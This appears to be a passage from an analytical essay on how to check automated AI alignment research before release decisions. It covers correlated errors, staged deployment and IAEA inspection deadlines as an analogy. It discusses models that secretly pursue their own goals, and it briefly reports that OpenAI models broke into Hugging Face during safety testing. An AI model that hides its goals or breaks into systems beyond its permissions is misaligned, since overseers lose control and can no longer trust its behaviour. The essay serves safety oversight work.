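Shared errors change these figures. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a broken set of tests has made all 20 results flawed, and each result also has a separate 1% chance of its own flaw. Each result is still about 2% likely to be flawed, but the chance that at least one is flawed falls from 33% to 19%, because the flaws tend to occur together. The chance that all 20 are flawed rises to 1%, when it would be practically zero if flaws were independent. If the auditors cannot see what is wrong with the tests, 20 clean audits leave the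 chance that all 20 results are flawed at about 1%.

Correlated errors lower the risk when every result has to be right, but raise it when the results are supposed to back each other up. If the release would be unsafe only when all 20 results were wrong, assuming independence would make the risk look negligible.

Late evidence cannot prevent a mistake the laboratory has already made. If the laboratory releases the model today and a replication fails in six weeks, the failure may show who made the mistake and improve the next decision. It can help remedy the current mistake only if the laboratory can still withdraw the model and undo the harm.

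### Why alignment lacks safe feedback

Most sciences correct their errors by building on earlier results and seeing what fails. Bowkis and colleagues note that this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. In alignment, the decisive test of an over-optimistic safety assessment may be deploying the model, which could cause the disaster the assessment was meant to prevent.

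In one imagined programme, each generation of AI agents helps to study the next. Researchers combine the results into an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that the next model is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor. One wrong assessment can therefore undermine those that follow. If each generation had an independent 5% chance of being wrongly approved, the chance of at least one wrong approval over five generations would be about 23%.

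An assessment can be wrong even if each paper behind it states its uncertainty correctly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest the next model is safe and all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, all ten would mislead about one time in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that the theory is false, and a false theory makes every paper misleading, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 5%. Adding an eleventh paper based on the same theory would not reduce the risk below 5%.

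Papers can share errors because the agents that wrote them have the same weights and training data, their reviewers have the same biases, or the research uses the same methods. Checking pairs of papers for links will not reveal every dependency. For example, someone could toss two coins and lay a third heads up if the first two match and tails up if they don't. Any two of the coins would look independent, but together they would determine the third. Dependencies can also appear suddenly, when a new model gains an ability that many earlier papers assumed models lacked.

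Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks as a possible aid. These diagrams show which uncertainties depend on which, so that researchers don't count the same assumption many times. They can only include dependencies that somebody has thought of.

The argument shows how an assessment could become overconfident, but not how often this happens. Assessments based on human research have the same problem. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI agents, which are more alike than human researchers and produce more papers to combine.

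### The case for automating alignment research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that refusing to automate alignment research is also risky. If AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI, human researchers may be too few and too slow to make the new systems safe.

He is most hopeful about experimental alignment research, because people have a good record of judging ordinary experimental science. Experiments on AI models also run at computer speed, and researchers can study a model's behaviour and its internal workings. Automated experiments could help researchers learn how to evaluate work that is harder to test.

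This is a good reply to the claim that alignment has no useful feedback. If faster experiments cut the delay in the running example from six weeks to one, exposure would fall from 24 flawed outputs to four.

Researchers could also test evaluation methods on questions that already have answers. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests with completed research projects. These tests would show how well a method works before an important decision depends on it, although success on old questions may not carry over to a more capable model.

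Carlsmith also suggests that people could review automated research as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. This suits low-stakes work. But in the running example, the agents complete another 1,200 outputs before late evidence reveals a problem, so the laboratory would also need to stop and check before a release.

He concedes that safety cases are different. Developers can try again if a flaw ruins an attempt to make a model more capable, but they may not get a second chance if a safety case is flawed. He also considers writing a safety case partly conceptual work, because it requires combining many kinds of evidence into one judgement of risk.

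The disagreement is therefore more about that final judgement than about whether agents can do useful experiments. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers will not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Bowkis and colleagues think people make systematic errors when judging what all the evidence means. Better experiments would help with both, but the judgement would still be needed.

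### Gradual and reversible deployment

Another reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that a company can deploy a model in stages. It can start with a few users and limited permissions, wait to see whether problems appear, and withdraw the model if they do. This would divide one high-stakes decision into several smaller ones.

Staged deployment works well if problems are visible, grow in proportion to use and can be fixed. Suppose a pilot handles 100,000 tasks without a serious failure, and the company would have noticed any that occurred. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3 in 100,000. At ten million tasks a week, full deployment could still cause up to 300 serious failures a week. An intermediate stage of a million tasks without a serious failure would lower that figure to 30. If each stage took six weeks, so that late evidence could arrive, full deployment would begin after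 twelve weeks.

Some failures may not show up in a small pilot. A model may behave well until it gets access to more powerful tools, or until many copies of it interact. Some steps are also irreversible. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights cannot recall every copy.

A model can cause harm even before its release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that in July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing company Apollo Research, argued afterwards that external deployment is no longer the important barrier for harm. Staged deployment therefore has to begin inside the company, with limits on what a model can access during training and testing.

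Gradual deployment is a good answer to Bowkis and colleagues when a model's early failures would be small and recoverable. But the company still needs a reliable assessment before the first stage begins if the model could do irreversible harm during that stage.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

Nuclear safeguards show one way to decide how quickly evidence has to arrive. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not secretly divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It decides how soon it needs evidence by working backwards from the harm.

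The agency defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material at which it can no longer rule out the possibility of a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. It also estimates the *conversion time*, how long a country would need to turn each kind of material into metal weapon components. For this estimate, the agency cautiously assumes that the necessary factories exist, that the country has tested the process, and that the other parts of the bomb are ready. The 2001 edition of the agency's safeguards glossary sets a goal for how soon inspections should detect a diversion.

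| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, not irradiated | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of these, not irradiated | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals determine how often inspectors visit. The IAEA can accept longer timeliness goals for a country in which it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. In the 2022 edition, it also describes mapping the possible routes to a bomb and concentrating on the more significant steps. It distinguishes an abrupt diversion, which takes a significant quantity at once, from a protracted one, which takes small amounts until they add up to a significant quantity.

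A laboratory could plan its checks in the same way. Suppose it intends to release a model in eight weeks, the release depends on the training method that reduces deception, and changing the plan would take a week. Evidence about the method must arrive within seven weeks, so a six-week replication would be just fast enough. If the release were only four weeks away, the laboratory would have to postpone it, find a faster test or make a decision that doesn't depend on the method.

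The time needed to respond to evidence is easy to overlook. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, finds the conversion time of 7–10 days reasonable, partly because he estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He is therefore puzzled that the detection goal is one month. He thinks even a month leaves too little time for diplomacy, and that 7–10 days is too short for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to the UN Security Council. He adds that limited resources and resistance from member countries make inspections less frequent than the goals require.

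Recent events in Iran show what can happen when inspectors miss a deadline. Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should verify highly enriched uranium every month. But the agency has been unable to verify Iran's stockpile since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Satellite images showed vehicles near a tunnel complex used for storage, but without access the agency could not confirm the purpose of activity at the enrichment sites, the newspaper reported in *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* (2026).

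The International Atomic Energy Agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, 15 months after the bombing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In November the agency still could not conclude that Iran had diverted no material, which doesn't mean it had found a diversion. The agency's glossary lists denial of access as a possible anomaly. A laboratory could similarly treat a missing replication as a reason to wait rather than as a pass.

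Jennekens and Lovett (1989) noted in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* that safeguards experts have also disagreed about whether to improve the speed or the sensitivity of detection. A laboratory faces much the same choice when it decides whether to audit now or later. When the IAEA plans samples, its "high" detection probability is 90%, and it usually keeps the false alarm rate to 5% or less. The laboratory would need five independent audits of an output to reach 90%, and at least one of them would raise a false alarm on 41% of sound outputs.

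The comparison has limits. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and engineers can estimate how long it takes to make a bomb component, but nobody has comparable figures for how quickly a false research result leads to a disaster. Countries divert material deliberately, whereas most research flaws are probably accidental. The time from result to harm may also shrink as AI agents speed up the work in between, so the laboratory would have to keep revising its deadlines.

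### What it costs to protect one decision

The first step is to trace which results the decision depends on and audit those before anything else. In the example, auditing all 20 would use the whole budget for two weeks, and the 400 new outputs arriving in that time would go unaudited.

Tracing can also miss load-bearing results. If it missed five, each with a 2% chance of a flaw, the risk after 20 clean audits would be 31% instead of 24%. Reducing the number of load-bearing results would help more, since with only five in total, the risk would be about 10% before any audits.

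Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new outputs that keep as much of its information as possible. Another agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those outputs alone, and its success would measure how much information they preserve. Experts would have less to check, but if the original conclusions were wrong, an accurate summary would repeat the error.

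The second step is a holding period, during which nobody may base a high-stakes decision on a result. If the laboratory holds all 20 results for six weeks and each then passes an audit informed by late evidence, the chance that at least one is flawed falls to about 9%. But late evidence often comes from people using a result, and banning all use could prevent that evidence from arriving, so the laboratory should allow low-stakes experiments during the holding period and arrange replications itself.

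Holding all outputs would keep 1,200 waiting at any time. Banning only the high-stakes use of load-bearing results would be less disruptive, but it could still delay a useful safety measure. Finishing those results early would shorten the wait. If the laboratory completed the 20 results evenly over the twelve weeks before the decision, half would already have late evidence, and the risk after 20 clean audits would be about 17%.

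Of these measures, independently replicating a result before relying on it takes the most expert time. We assume that a replication takes 12 expert hours and, as before, fails for 60% of flawed results and 10% of sound ones. The table compares several sets of checks on the 20 results, assuming that each result passes every check and that errors in different checks are independent.

| Checks on each result | Chance that at least one of the 20 is flawed | Expert hours | Chance that 20 sound results would all pass |
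|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0 | – |
| Audit on arrival | 24% | 120 | 12% |
| Audit on arrival and replication | 11% | 360 | 1.5% |
| Audit after six weeks | 9% | 120 | 12% |
| Three audits after six weeks | 0.4% | 360 | 0.2% |

The figure of 0.4% is optimistic, because the three auditors would all see the same late evidence and could make the same mistake. A replication by the same kind of agent with the same test questions would have a similar weakness. The laboratory could instead use a different model, different questions and a team that had not seen the original conclusion, but the replication would then be slower and more expensive.

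Even sound results would usually fail at least one check, so the laboratory also needs time to investigate flags before the decision. Otherwise it will have to either abandon the release or dismiss warnings it hasn't understood.

### Days instead of weeks

Some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days instead of weeks to check a model before release. Testers often share a single connection to the model, with limits on use, and larger tests need more computing power. This evidence comes from interviews, so it does not show how common such short deadlines are.

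Testers also depend on companies' goodwill, because companies give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that evaluators therefore have to stay on good terms with companies. He attributes the short deadlines and limited access to this dependence.

If the laboratory in the running example had one week before its release, its experts could audit only ten of the 20 load-bearing results. Even if all ten passed, there would be a 29% chance that at least one of the 20 was flawed. Any late evidence about results from the previous six weeks would arrive after the testing period had begun, and much of it after the release.

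Starting earlier would give testers more time. Hobbhahn and some other evaluators want outside testing during training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) similarly criticizes work on alignment safety cases for tending to justify a system after its development, whereas developers in other safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce risks throughout a system's life. When it first planned the model, the laboratory could list the results its decision would depend on, then start replicating each one as soon as it was finished. Testers would still have to repeat the most important checks on the final version, because later training can change how a model behaves.
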